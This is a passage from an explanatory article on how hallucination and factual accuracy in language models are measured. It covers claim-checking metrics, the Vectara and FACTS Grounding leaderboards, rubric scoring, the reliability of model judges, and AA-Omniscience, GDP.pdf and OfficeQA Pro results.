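$K$ is the number of correct claims that a good answer in that field would be expected to contain. If $K$ is 20, a response with ten claims, all correct, has $P=1$ and $R=0.5$, so it scores 0.67. A response with 24 claims, four of them false, scores 0.91. That ranking may be right for a general question, but it probably isn't for a legal memo, because $R$ measures how many correct claims the memo contains, regardless of which ones they are. A lease summary with twenty correct details about the premises would get $R=1$ even if it left out the landlord's right to end the lease. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) drops $R$, reports the number of supported claims and judges helpfulness separately.

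### What has followed VeriScore

Newer methods mostly try to make checking more efficient. VeriFastScore (2025) trains a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to extract and label all the claims in roughly one pass over the text and the collected evidence. Its results correlate strongly with VeriScore's, and it takes much less time. EAVer uses one trained agent for the whole process. It argues that fixed pipelines are expensive, repeat searches for related claims, process every claim in the same way and cannot learn from the final result.

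None of these has replaced VeriScore, which researchers in 2026 still use as a main metric or as a baseline to improve on, though they run it with different models. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used GPT-4o for its final evaluation, and *Only Say What You Know* used GPT-5. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* used GPT-5.4 for every method it compared, so that differences between methods would not reflect differences between models. VeriScores from different papers should not be compared without checking which model each paper used.

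### Vectara's summary leaderboard

Public leaderboards for grounded writing mostly judge a whole response at once instead of splitting it into claims. Vectara, a company that sells search and hallucination-detection software, has run one since 2023. Each model summarises a set of articles that Vectara keeps private. A classifier called HHEM then scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with its article, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. This rate excludes refusals, so Vectara also publishes an answer rate.

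By late 2025 the leading models had similar scores, and Vectara replaced its test set of 1,000 articles with one of over 7,700. The new articles run up to 32,000 tokens and cover subjects including law, medicine and finance. About half are difficult texts, such as a reference manual for a computer chip. Hallucination rates rose, and they were higher for longer and more complex articles.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest model, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. One possible reason the stronger models did worse is that the prompt instructs models not to infer anything. A stronger model may be more inclined to draw a conclusion, and a strict checker would fail the summary even if the conclusion is sound. Vectara's figures do not separate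 sound conclusions from invented facts.

The rates also measure the share of summaries that contain an error, not the share of claims that are wrong. If each summary contained 20 independent claims, a 10% rate would mean that about one claim in 190 was wrong. A model that writes longer summaries has more chances to make an error, although the prompt limits each summary to 20% of the article's length.

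Vectara's researchers have looked for a better method than a classifier. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues) describes FaithJudge, which gives a model judge (a language model that grades another model's output) examples of hallucinations that people have marked. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* lists hallucination rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B.

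### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark (2024) has 1,719 examples that require longer answers. Each contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as a question or a summary, and an instruction to use only the document. The prompt writers avoided anything that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning. The test therefore measures whether a model sticks to the text and would not cover an arithmetic error such as a wrong rent total.

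*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version. Two model judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, read each response with its document. A judge passes the response only if the prompt and document support every claim that needs support. The judges also disqualify answers that dodge the request. For example, if a user asks why revenue fell in the third quarter and the model replies only that the company faced challenges, the response fails even though the document supports it. The final score averages the two judges' pass rates.

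| Model | FACTS Grounding score, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% ± 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% ± 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 61.8% ± 2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% ± 2.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% ± 2.3 |
| o3 | 36.2% ± 2.2 |

By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. As on Vectara's leaderboard, newer models did not always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored far below GPT-5.

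These scores look worse than those from the first version of the test, on which LLM Stats lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%. Google kept the same prompts but replaced the judges and revised their instructions, which probably accounts for most of the 14-point drop.

### Grading with a rubric

Claim checking starts from the text and looks for evidence. A rubric starts from what an expert expects and looks for it in the text, so it can catch omissions. Let $N$ be the number of attempts, $m_i$ the number of criteria for attempt $i$, and $x_{ij}$ equal to 1 if attempt $i$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not. Then

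$$\text{mean criterion score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i}x_{ij}$$

$$\text{all-criteria pass rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{m_i}x_{ij}$$

The product is 1 only if every criterion is met. With 13 criteria, each met 97% of the time independently, the mean criterion score is 97% but the all-criteria pass rate is $0.97^{13}$, or about 67%. With 30 criteria, it would be about 40%. Without independence, the pass rate for 13 criteria could range from 61%, if no attempt had more than one failure, to 97%, if all the criteria failed in the same attempts.

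Some tests require a high score but not a perfect one. In the tax version of Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, an attempt passes if it reaches 95% of the rubric, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts. If all criteria have equal weight, a 95% threshold requires a perfect result on a 13-item rubric but allows one miss on a 20-item rubric. A model that meets each criterion 97% of the time would pass a 20-item task 88% of the time under that rule and 54% of the time if it had to meet every criterion.

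The mean criterion score suits a developer who wants to see gradual progress. The all-criteria pass rate is closer to what a client needs, but only if every criterion is essential, because one trivial or badly worded criterion can make an excellent memo fail.

A rubric can also miss an invented detail that its author did not foresee. In an image test from the same FACTS suite, a model described a mural and covered all four essential facts, but gave the wrong colour for the artist's signature. The judge caught the error because a non-essential fact on the list happened to record the colour. Cheng and colleagues therefore require an accurate answer in that test to cover the essential facts and contradict nothing. Professional tests could similarly combine a rubric to catch omissions with claim checking to catch invented details.

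### How accurate model judges are

All these methods now depend on a model to assign the labels, and the evidence on how well models do this is sobering. Cheng and colleagues compared their judges with human ratings of 320 responses. The precision and recall they report imply that people rated 252 responses as grounded and 68 as ungrounded, and that the judges did as follows:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught | Grounded responses wrongly failed | Agreement with people |
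|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 (49%) | 42 of 252 (17%) | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 (68%) | 69 of 252 (27%) | 71.6% |
| A judge that passes everything | 0 of 68 | 0 of 252 | 78.8% |

A judge that passed every response would have agreed with people more often than either model did, but it would be useless because it would never catch a failing response. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose their judges by a measure that gives equal weight to passing and failing responses. A report that a judge "agrees with experts 80% of the time" is hard to interpret without knowing how often a judge would agree by always giving the more common answer.

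Small changes in a judge's instructions can affect its results as much as the choice of model. With the older prompt, GPT-5 caught only 19 of the 68 ungrounded responses and wrongly failed 18 of the 252 grounded ones. After a slight change to the prompt, it caught 46 and wrongly failed 69.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested popular specialised detectors on answers based on supplied documents, some of them very long. The detectors fell well short of the best possible performance, and asking a language model to judge was competitive with them. Errors in the human labels also made detection worse. Some apparent judge errors are probably human errors, since even Min and colleagues' annotators agreed on only 88% of the claims in Perplexity's short biographies.

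Judges also tend to favour their own output. Cheng and colleagues use judges from two companies, Google and OpenAI, to reduce this bias, but both judges also compete on the leaderboard, where they came second and third. The top four models all came from these two companies. This could reflect favouritism, but the leading models may simply be better, and several other OpenAI models scored near the bottom. A panel with no competing models would settle whether favouritism affected the ranking. The bias seems to matter less when a judge only compares a short answer with a known correct one. For the suite's closed-book questions, a single Gemini judge produced the same ranking as a panel of Gemini, o3 and Grok 4.

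The judge's accuracy is also limited by the material it receives. A judge with only the answer must rely on memory or on how plausible the text sounds, and a false notice period can sound as plausible as the true one. A judge with a rubric but no file can confirm the listed facts, but it cannot tell whether an extra claim came from the file or was made up. With the full file, the judge can check everything in principle, though it may miss the decisive passage just as the model being tested did. When interpreting a benchmark's hallucination rate, it helps to know which of these its judge received.

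Judge errors also accumulate over a rubric. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are independent, a flawless answer to a task with 13 criteria still fails 23% of the time.

### Recovering the real error rate

When errors are rare, even a good judge can report a rate that is far too high. Suppose that 1% of claims are false and that the judge catches 90% of false claims but wrongly flags 2% of true ones. Out of 10,000 claims:

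| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| True claims | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The judge's 288 flags give an error rate of 2.9%, almost three times the real rate, and 198 of them (69%) are mistaken. In the FACTS comparison, most flags also disagreed with the human ratings, including 42 of Gemini's 75 and 69 of GPT-5's 115.

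The real rate can be recovered if the judge's own error rates are known. Let $\pi$ be the real rate, $s$ the share of false claims that the judge catches, $f$ the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, and $r$ the rate it reports. Then $r = s\pi + f(1-\pi)$, which rearranges to

$$\pi=\frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, this is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 1%.

The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimate of $f$. If a tester gives the judge 500 claims known to be true and it flags ten, the estimate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 3.6%. Over that range, the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 2%. When errors are rare, it is more dependable to have a person check all the flagged claims, or a random sample of them, as well as a random sample of the unflagged claims. In the example, 31% of the flags are correct, which accounts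 for 0.9% of all claims, and the missed errors add 0.1%, for a total error rate of 1%. The sample of unflagged claims has to be large because only about one in 970 is false.

Comparisons between two models are more reliable, as long as the judge treats both alike, because false flags raise both reported error rates. But false flags also make relative improvements look smaller. If a new release halved the real error rate from 1% to 0.5%, the reported rate would fall only from 2.9% to 2.4%.

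A judge's error rates on one set of responses may not hold for another. In the FACTS comparison, the two judges wrongly failed 22% of grounded responses on average. If the judges' average error rates applied to every model, a model whose responses were all grounded would score about 78%, just above the top leaderboard score of 76.2% in March 2026, and a model whose responses were all ungrounded would score about 42%. But o3 scored lower, at 36.2%, so either the judges' error rates differ between models or disqualified answers lowered its score. A tester who wants to correct a score should measure the judge's error rates on responses from the model being tested, about the kind of document it will be used for.

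## Testing what a model states from memory

Vectara's leaderboard and FACTS Grounding test what a model writes about a document in its prompt. But professional work also uses facts from outside that document. A memo on a lease might cite a court decision about guarantees, give the year a statute took effect or describe typical rents in the area. Unless the model searched for these facts, it stated them from memory, and comparing the memo with the lease cannot show whether they are true. A closed-book test measures how often a model gets such facts right and how often it guesses when it does not know them.

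A model that can search still relies on memory to choose what to search for. The launch announcement of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of what models state from memory, gives the example of a question about "MCP". A model should not search for "Multi Client Persistence" when the user clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that misjudges what it can answer from memory may also fail to search at all.

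### How AA-Omniscience works

People wrote the questions for earlier tests of this kind, such as OpenAI's SimpleQA. For the original AA-Omniscience, an agent using GPT-5 wrote the questions from facts in authoritative sources (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Each question had one short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number. The agent then filtered the questions for similarity, difficulty and ambiguity, and people reviewed the results.

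The agent rewrote some vague questions and dropped others. The question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have many answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed, which tested knowledge of a web page rather than of Python. To keep the test difficult, Artificial Analysis also tried the questions on models from many laboratories.

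The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. One example in the grading instructions asks which county contained the farm in dispute in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 decision of the Arkansas Supreme Court. The answer is Faulkner County. A wrong answer such as "Polk County" could easily go unnoticed in a legal memo.

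Each model answers without documents or tools. The prompt asks for the answer alone and adds that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, though it doesn't state a penalty. A model judge then gives each response one of four labels. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the correct answer is 24.8, the labels work as follows:

| Label | Example response |
|---|---|
| Correct | "24.8" |
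| Partially correct | "25", which is right but not precise enough |
| Incorrect | "28.0" |
| Not attempted | "I'm not certain" |

A response of "I don't know" followed by two possible answers also counts as not attempted. The test therefore counts only confident errors as hallucinations, which is close to the definition Kim and colleagues favour.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had published from the first version, as well as questions that models now answer too well for the results to be informative. It also corrected questions that were ambiguous or wrong and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

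The test's questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues also warn that questions written by GPT-5 could favour models from the same family. A more important limit is that the questions are deliberately difficult, and a model will make fewer errors on well-known facts. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how many errors a typical memo will contain.

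### Three scores from four counts

Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. The three main scores are

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, adds a point for each correct answer and deducts one for each incorrect answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers as a share of all the questions the model did not get right.

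Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of incorrect answers, so the model answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly (79 − 67). Its hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right, which is about 12/21, or 57%. The other 9% of questions are abstentions and partially correct answers. Because the published scores are whole numbers, the exact rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

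These figures are for Fable 5.2 as Anthropic sells it. The leaderboard labels the entry "Default Fallback", a setting in which another model can answer questions that a safety system flags. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Claude Fable 5 with this setting in June, the fallback handled about 8% of tasks across all its benchmarks, mostly scientific questions.

The formulas also show why the October revision affected the scores differently. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, answers 15 incorrectly and abstains on 15. If the testers drop 40 of the questions it got right, its accuracy falls from 70% to 50% and its net score from 55 to 25. Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that rate is based only on the questions it did not get right, and those are the same. Adding or correcting questions could still change the rate.

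### What the hallucination rate does not mean

It is easy to read a hallucination rate of 57% as meaning that more than half of Fable 5.2's answers are wrong. The real share is much lower:

| Question about Fable 5.2 | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all the questions did it answer incorrectly? | 12 of 100 | 12% |
| What share of the answers it gave were incorrect? | 12 of 91 to 100 | 12–13% |
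| What share of the questions it did not get right did it answer incorrectly? | 12 of 21 | 57% |

The second row has a range because the scores do not separate partial answers from abstentions among the remaining responses.

A DeepLearning.AI article, *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, makes this misreading by defining the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It reports an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, which cannot both be shares of all answers because they add up to 142%. The 88% is the share of incorrect answers among the 46% of questions Gemini did not get right, so it answered about 40% of all questions incorrectly. Another article from the same publisher, *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning*, defines the rate correctly.

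Other reports give a hallucination rate without saying what it is a percentage of. In the key points at the top of *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, The Decoder mentions a hallucination rate of 50% and questions the model's reliability in high-stakes work. A reader who saw only that summary could reasonably conclude that half of the model's answers were wrong.

The hallucination rate can rise when a model becomes more useful. For example, a model might answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, answer 10 incorrectly and abstain on 40. Its hallucination rate is 20%, because it gave incorrect answers to 10 of the 50 questions it did not get right. If a new version correctly answers 30 of the questions on which the old one abstained, and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 50%, because the same 10 incorrect answers are now divided by only 20 questions.

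The published figures for Claude Fable 5 changed in a similar way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a net score of 40 and a hallucination rate of 55% at the model's launch in June 2026. By September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its accuracy as 65.4% and its hallucination rate as 63.6%. The hallucination rate had risen by almost nine points, but the share of all questions answered incorrectly had risen only from about 21% to 22%. This is probably because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the judge in August from Gemini 3 Flash Preview to GPT-5.6 Luna, which seems to have marked more of the model's answers as correct.

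### Low rates from caution

Gemini 4 Argon at high effort has a hallucination rate of only 4%, so it answers at most about 4% of all questions incorrectly, no more than a third of Fable 5.2's share. But it also gives fewer correct answers. Fable 5.2, at different settings, has the three highest net scores, from 67 down to 64, so Argon's net score can be no higher than 64. This means Argon's accuracy is about 66% or lower, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2 at maximum effort.

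Very small models can also achieve low rates. LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, just behind the two best Gemini entries. A model that small can answer few of the questions correctly, so it can only get such a low rate by declining most of them. Declining to answer can also help the net score. A program that always replied "I don't know" would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025.

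Results from the first version show that the hallucination rate is of little use on its own. The shares of incorrect answers and most of the net scores below can be calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Incorrect, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
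| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort (2026) | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |

Haiku's hallucination rate is about a third of Fable 5.1's, yet the two models answered almost the same share of questions incorrectly. Fable 5.1 answered four times as many correctly, while Haiku gave more incorrect answers than correct ones. Jackson and colleagues also found that larger models tend to be more accurate but do not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

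The choice between a knowledgeable model and a cautious one depends on how much harm an error does. The net score gives correct and incorrect answers equal and opposite weight, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. The next table applies larger penalties to the results of Fable 5.2 and a hypothetical cautious model. The cautious model has an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 4%, so it answers 2% of all the questions incorrectly.

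| Points lost per incorrect answer | Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 48 |
| 3 | 43 | 44 |
| 9 | −29 | 32 |

At a penalty of about 3, the two models score the same, and above that the cautious model scores higher. Fable 5.2 might abstain more often if the prompt stated the larger penalty. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to half a point, so that a model that refuses everything would rank lower. A larger penalty seems more appropriate for legal or medical work, where an invented authority can do much more harm than a gap that someone has to look up.

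The leading model also varied by subject in the 2025 results, with Claude 4.1 Opus first in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. A law firm should therefore look at the law results before the overall score. A team testing a model missing from the leaderboard can use the questions Artificial Analysis publishes. When version 1.1 came out, net scores on the public and private questions were almost identical across 86 models. However, Jackson and colleagues caution that the first public set was too small for reliable results in a single domain.

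### From test questions to a memo

Suppose Fable 5.2 writes a memo that includes ten facts from memory, each as obscure as the test questions. If each has a 13% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 75%. The real risk could be lower, because most background facts are better known and a model writing a memo can leave out what it is unsure of. It could also be higher, because few users tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than guessing. AA-Omniscience results can't show whether the real risk is higher or lower, because the models tested answer one direct question at a time.

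A model's confident tone does little to help reviewers find its errors. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions in the first version, and about a quarter of its answers were incorrect. When such a model states the holding of an obscure case without hedging, a reviewer still needs to look up the case.

The closed-book hallucination rate is a poor guide to whether a model will stay faithful to a supplied file. A model can be bad at recognising what it doesn't know but good at using a passage it is given. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 88%, against 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Gemini scored higher on FACTS Grounding. Conversely, a model that readily admits it doesn't know an obscure date may still overlook an amendment or add up a column incorrectly.

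## Answering questions about PDFs and records

People often attach a file, such as an insurance policy or a set of accounts, and ask a language model about it. If the file contains the answer, a wrong reply means the model failed to find, read or apply the relevant information. FACTS Grounding tests this with requests that need no expert knowledge or mathematics. The GDP.pdf and OfficeQA Pro tests include both expert knowledge and mathematics, and the best models still fail a large share of the questions.

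### How GDP.pdf works

Garre and colleagues at Surge AI collected questions from professionals in ten fields, including law, insurance, construction and human resources. Each contributor submitted a question from their own work and the PDF it concerned. Several frontier models then tried to answer each question. The team kept a question only if at least two models made a major error, which could be giving a materially wrong answer, missing decisive evidence or fabricating a claim. They also rejected ambiguous questions and those that a model could answer without the file.

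The expert then wrote a rubric listing the facts an answer must contain and the claims it must not make. As a check, the expert's own answer had to pass and a deliberately bad answer had to fail. The finished test has 100 questions.

Each model receives the question and the original PDF but no tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash judges each criterion separately, and the main score is the percentage of answers that meet every criterion, averaged over five runs. The judge is not given the PDF or the expert's answer, so an answer that passes may still contain a hallucination that no criterion covers. An answer can also fail just for leaving out a required fact, so a pass rate of 30% does not mean that 70% of answers contain hallucinations.

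### Scores on GDP.pdf

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest pass rate of 17 models, at 30.7%. Claude Fable 5 followed with 29.8%, and three models had pass rates of 2%.

Many failing answers are mostly right. In an earlier set of results, Surge AI reported that GPT-5.5 passed 25% of the questions but met 76.8% of the criteria on average, which implies that it met about 69% of them in the attempts it failed. Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, a separate run of the same test, includes a question about which types of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a group of connective-tissue disorders, are linked to a certain gene. Gemini 3.5 Flash met 10 of the 11 criteria but failed because it listed a related genetic condition as a separate type.

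Newer models have raised the top score only slightly. Surge AI's *GDP.pdf Leaderboard* now includes these results:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Maximum | 35.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 34.2% |
| Muse Wonder Full | Maximum | 33.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Maximum | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Maximum | 30.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 30.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Maximum | 29.8% |
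| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 28.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Maximum | 27.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Maximum | 26.4% |

Small gaps in this table mean little. With 100 questions and five runs, a score near 30% has a 95% margin of error of 4 to 9 points, depending on how consistently the model passes or fails the same questions. Some scores may come from fewer runs. Five runs of 100 questions can only produce multiples of 0.2%, so GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 30.7% suggests it was run three times.

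Gemini 4 Neon leads Artificial Analysis' run with 33.4% at high effort. Surge and Artificial Analysis handle the files differently, so this score does not show that Gemini 4 Neon is weaker than GPT-6.1 Sol. Surge sends the PDF to each developer's service, so its scores partly reflect how well that service processes PDFs. Artificial Analysis prepares the PDFs itself, including with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of a page into text. Surge's leaderboard also does not include Gemini 4 Neon. The research group Epoch AI publishes GDP.pdf scores, but it takes them from Surge, so they are not independent confirmation.

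Surge's scores also do not measure how an agent with tools would perform. Such an agent could enlarge part of a chart, search for a defined term or run code to sort a table. Its score would depend on the harness as well as the model, so it would need its own column.

### How the answers go wrong

Garre and colleagues checked the failures they describe against the source documents. The most common error was reading the wrong table cell, especially in tables with merged cells or stacked headers. One question was about how an employee's plan costs change after adding a dependent, which depends on how long the employee has worked there. One model used the wrong length-of-service band, while another used the right band but gave figures that were not in it.

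Models often find the right chart and then misread it. One engineering question asks for a light-intensity threshold at a given ambient brightness and wavelength. Answering it requires choosing the correct curve on a plot with logarithmic scales, where equal distances represent equal ratios. Models found the plot but gave values well outside the plausible range of the curves. Newer models still make errors when reading charts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 73.4% without tools on Chartography, a chart-reading test.

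Models also miss footnotes. For one human resources question, models had to list the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave, using the announcement dates in a table that runs over several pages. Mastercard seems to belong among the first five, but a footnote gives a different date that puts it lower. Most models ignored the footnote and produced a plausible but wrong list.

One insurance question concerns a highway collision with a recreational vehicle that someone lives in full-time. The policyholder asks whether medical payments coverage and uninsured motorist coverage apply. The models correctly identified the driver at fault and read the insuring agreement, the part of the policy that grants coverage, but they never got to the exclusions. Under the exclusions, a vehicle used as a residence does not count as an "uninsured motor vehicle", and medical payments do not cover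 injuries it causes. The models therefore wrongly told the policyholder that coverage applied.

The model makes a similar mistake with the superseded deed sections mentioned earlier. It finds a passage that seems to answer the question and does not look for a later one that changes it. In all three cases, the model overlooks something in the file and hallucinates as a result, stating a false conclusion as fact.

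Models can also follow general knowledge instead of the document. When asked how to drill holes in pipe made from a particular titanium alloy, every model recommended brad-point bits, which have a sharp central tip. That is reasonable general machining advice, but the supplied document advises against these bits for this job and specifies a different drill profile. The error resembles the conflicts that Hu and colleagues studied, in which a strong association from training outweighs information in the prompt.

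Models also misread photos, maps and plans. In an example from Surge AI, a claims handler has photos of a roof and a map of a hailstorm's path. Models placed the house inside the hail zone although the map showed it outside, and they missed the hail damage and bird droppings visible in the photos. On a construction plan, models miscounted windows because they did not connect the window schedule to the labelled drawing on the next page.

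When a question asked for something missing from the file, such as a redacted figure, most models invented an answer.

Document length did not predict difficulty well. Several of the hardest items were one-line questions about a single table or figure, so a short question is not a reason to check the answer less carefully.

### What selecting hard questions does to a pass rate

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.6% with tools on MMMU Pro, a test of reasoning about images across academic subjects, compared with 30.7% on GDP.pdf. Garre and colleagues say the gap between GDP.pdf and broader tests exists because GDP.pdf checks whether the answer is based on the right evidence. That may be part of the reason, but the way the questions were selected would produce a large gap by itself.

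Suppose that professionals submit 1,000 questions, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard. Any frontier model passes an easy question 95% of the time and a hard one 30% of the time. The testers keep only the questions that two screening models both fail. If the models' errors are independent for questions of the same difficulty, the expected results are:

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
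| Questions submitted | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Passed by a typical model | 760 | 60 | 820 (82%) |
| Kept after both screening models fail | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| Kept questions that a third model passes | 1.9 | 29.4 | 31.3 (31%) |

The third model is as good as the others and passes 82% of the submitted questions, but it scores only 31% on the finished test. In general, if $p_i$ is the chance that a model passes question $i$, then

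$$\text{pass rate after screening}=\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^2}{\sum_i(1-p_i)^2}$$

Squaring $1-p_i$ gives the hard questions most of the weight. GDP.pdf's rule is looser, because several models attempt each question and only two have to fail, but it also gives hard questions more weight.

A model that passes 30% of GDP.pdf tasks could therefore have a much higher pass rate on ordinary work. Estimating that rate would require knowing how many submitted questions the screening models passed, which Garre and colleagues do not report. They warn that the scores apply to adversarially selected tasks, not to professional document work in general. Similarly, table misreadings were the most common failure on these hard questions but may not be the most common in everyday use.

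Choosing questions because a model failed them can also distort comparisons between models. If the screening model tends to repeat its mistakes, it will do badly on those questions, and a new model with different weaknesses will score higher even if it is no better overall. Garre and colleagues reduced this problem by screening with a pool of models instead of a fixed pair.

Every question in the test came from someone's job, and the best models fail about two-thirds of them. A firm can measure its own error rate by testing models on a random sample of the questions its staff ask, including the easy ones.

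### A century of Treasury Bulletins

GDP.pdf gives the model the relevant file, but in an office the model may first have to find it. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test by the data and AI company Databricks, has 133 questions about US Treasury Bulletins published since 1939. The collection has 89,000 pages and over 26 million numbers, and issues from before 1996 are scans of printed pages. One question asks for the difference between national defence spending in 1940 and 1953, using only the monthly figures and adjusting for inflation. The model has to find the right tables in two bulletins, look up a price index online and do the arithmetic.

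Almost all the answers are numbers, so software can grade them without a model judge. The main score requires an exact match, so 543.1 million counts as wrong if the correct answer is 543 million.

In March 2026 Databricks tested three agents, each using its developer's own harness. It gave them either the whole collection or just the pages needed for the answer, and supplied the files either as PDFs or in parsed form, already converted by software into text and tables.

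| Agent's model | Whole collection, PDFs | Whole collection, parsed | Right pages, PDFs | Right pages, parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 54.1% | 60.9% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 56.4% | 54.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 18.1% | 29.3% | 39.1% | 46.6% |

Parsing helped in every case. With the whole collection, it added 6 points for Claude, 11 for Gemini and 20 for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, parsing the whole collection helped slightly more than supplying the right pages as PDFs. The agents also worked about four to nine times faster with parsed files. The abstract reports a smaller average relative gain, 16.1%, which matches the results for the right pages. With the whole collection, relative gains ranged from 12.5% to 62.4%.

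The choice of parser also affects accuracy. In a separate experiment with the same three models in a harness that Databricks built, average accuracy was 50.4% with Databricks' own parser, 38.4% with the open-source Docling and 31.1% with unstructured.io. Databricks sells its parser, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. However, the test may put that parser at a disadvantage, because Databricks removed questions that two earlier agents had both answered correctly using its parsed files.

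Even with the right pages in parsed form, the best agent got a third of the questions wrong. In most of the remaining errors, the agent gave an imprecise final answer, for example by rounding too early, or used the wrong formula for a harder statistical question. Agents also took values from the wrong row or column. An exact-match score counts a small rounding error and a figure from the wrong year as equally wrong, although only the wrong-year figure is likely to mislead a client.

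These scores also depend on how the questions were selected. In the final step, Databricks removed 113 of its 246 questions because both earlier agents had answered them correctly. GPT-5.4 answered 75 of the remaining 133 correctly with the whole parsed collection, a score of 56%. If it also answered all 113 removed questions correctly, its score on the full set would be 76%. The sample labelled OfficeQA Pro in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) has 100 questions, 50 of them marked easy, so scores on it are not comparable with those above.

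Databricks found that the agents were consistently faster and more accurate than its human annotators, so a low score does not mean that people would do better.

### The right record beside a similar one

Professional files often contain several versions of nearly the same record, such as quarterly reports or successive drafts of a contract. In November 2026 the AI company Seekr published a study of how this affects answers. As Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reports, Seekr asked two models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements under three conditions:

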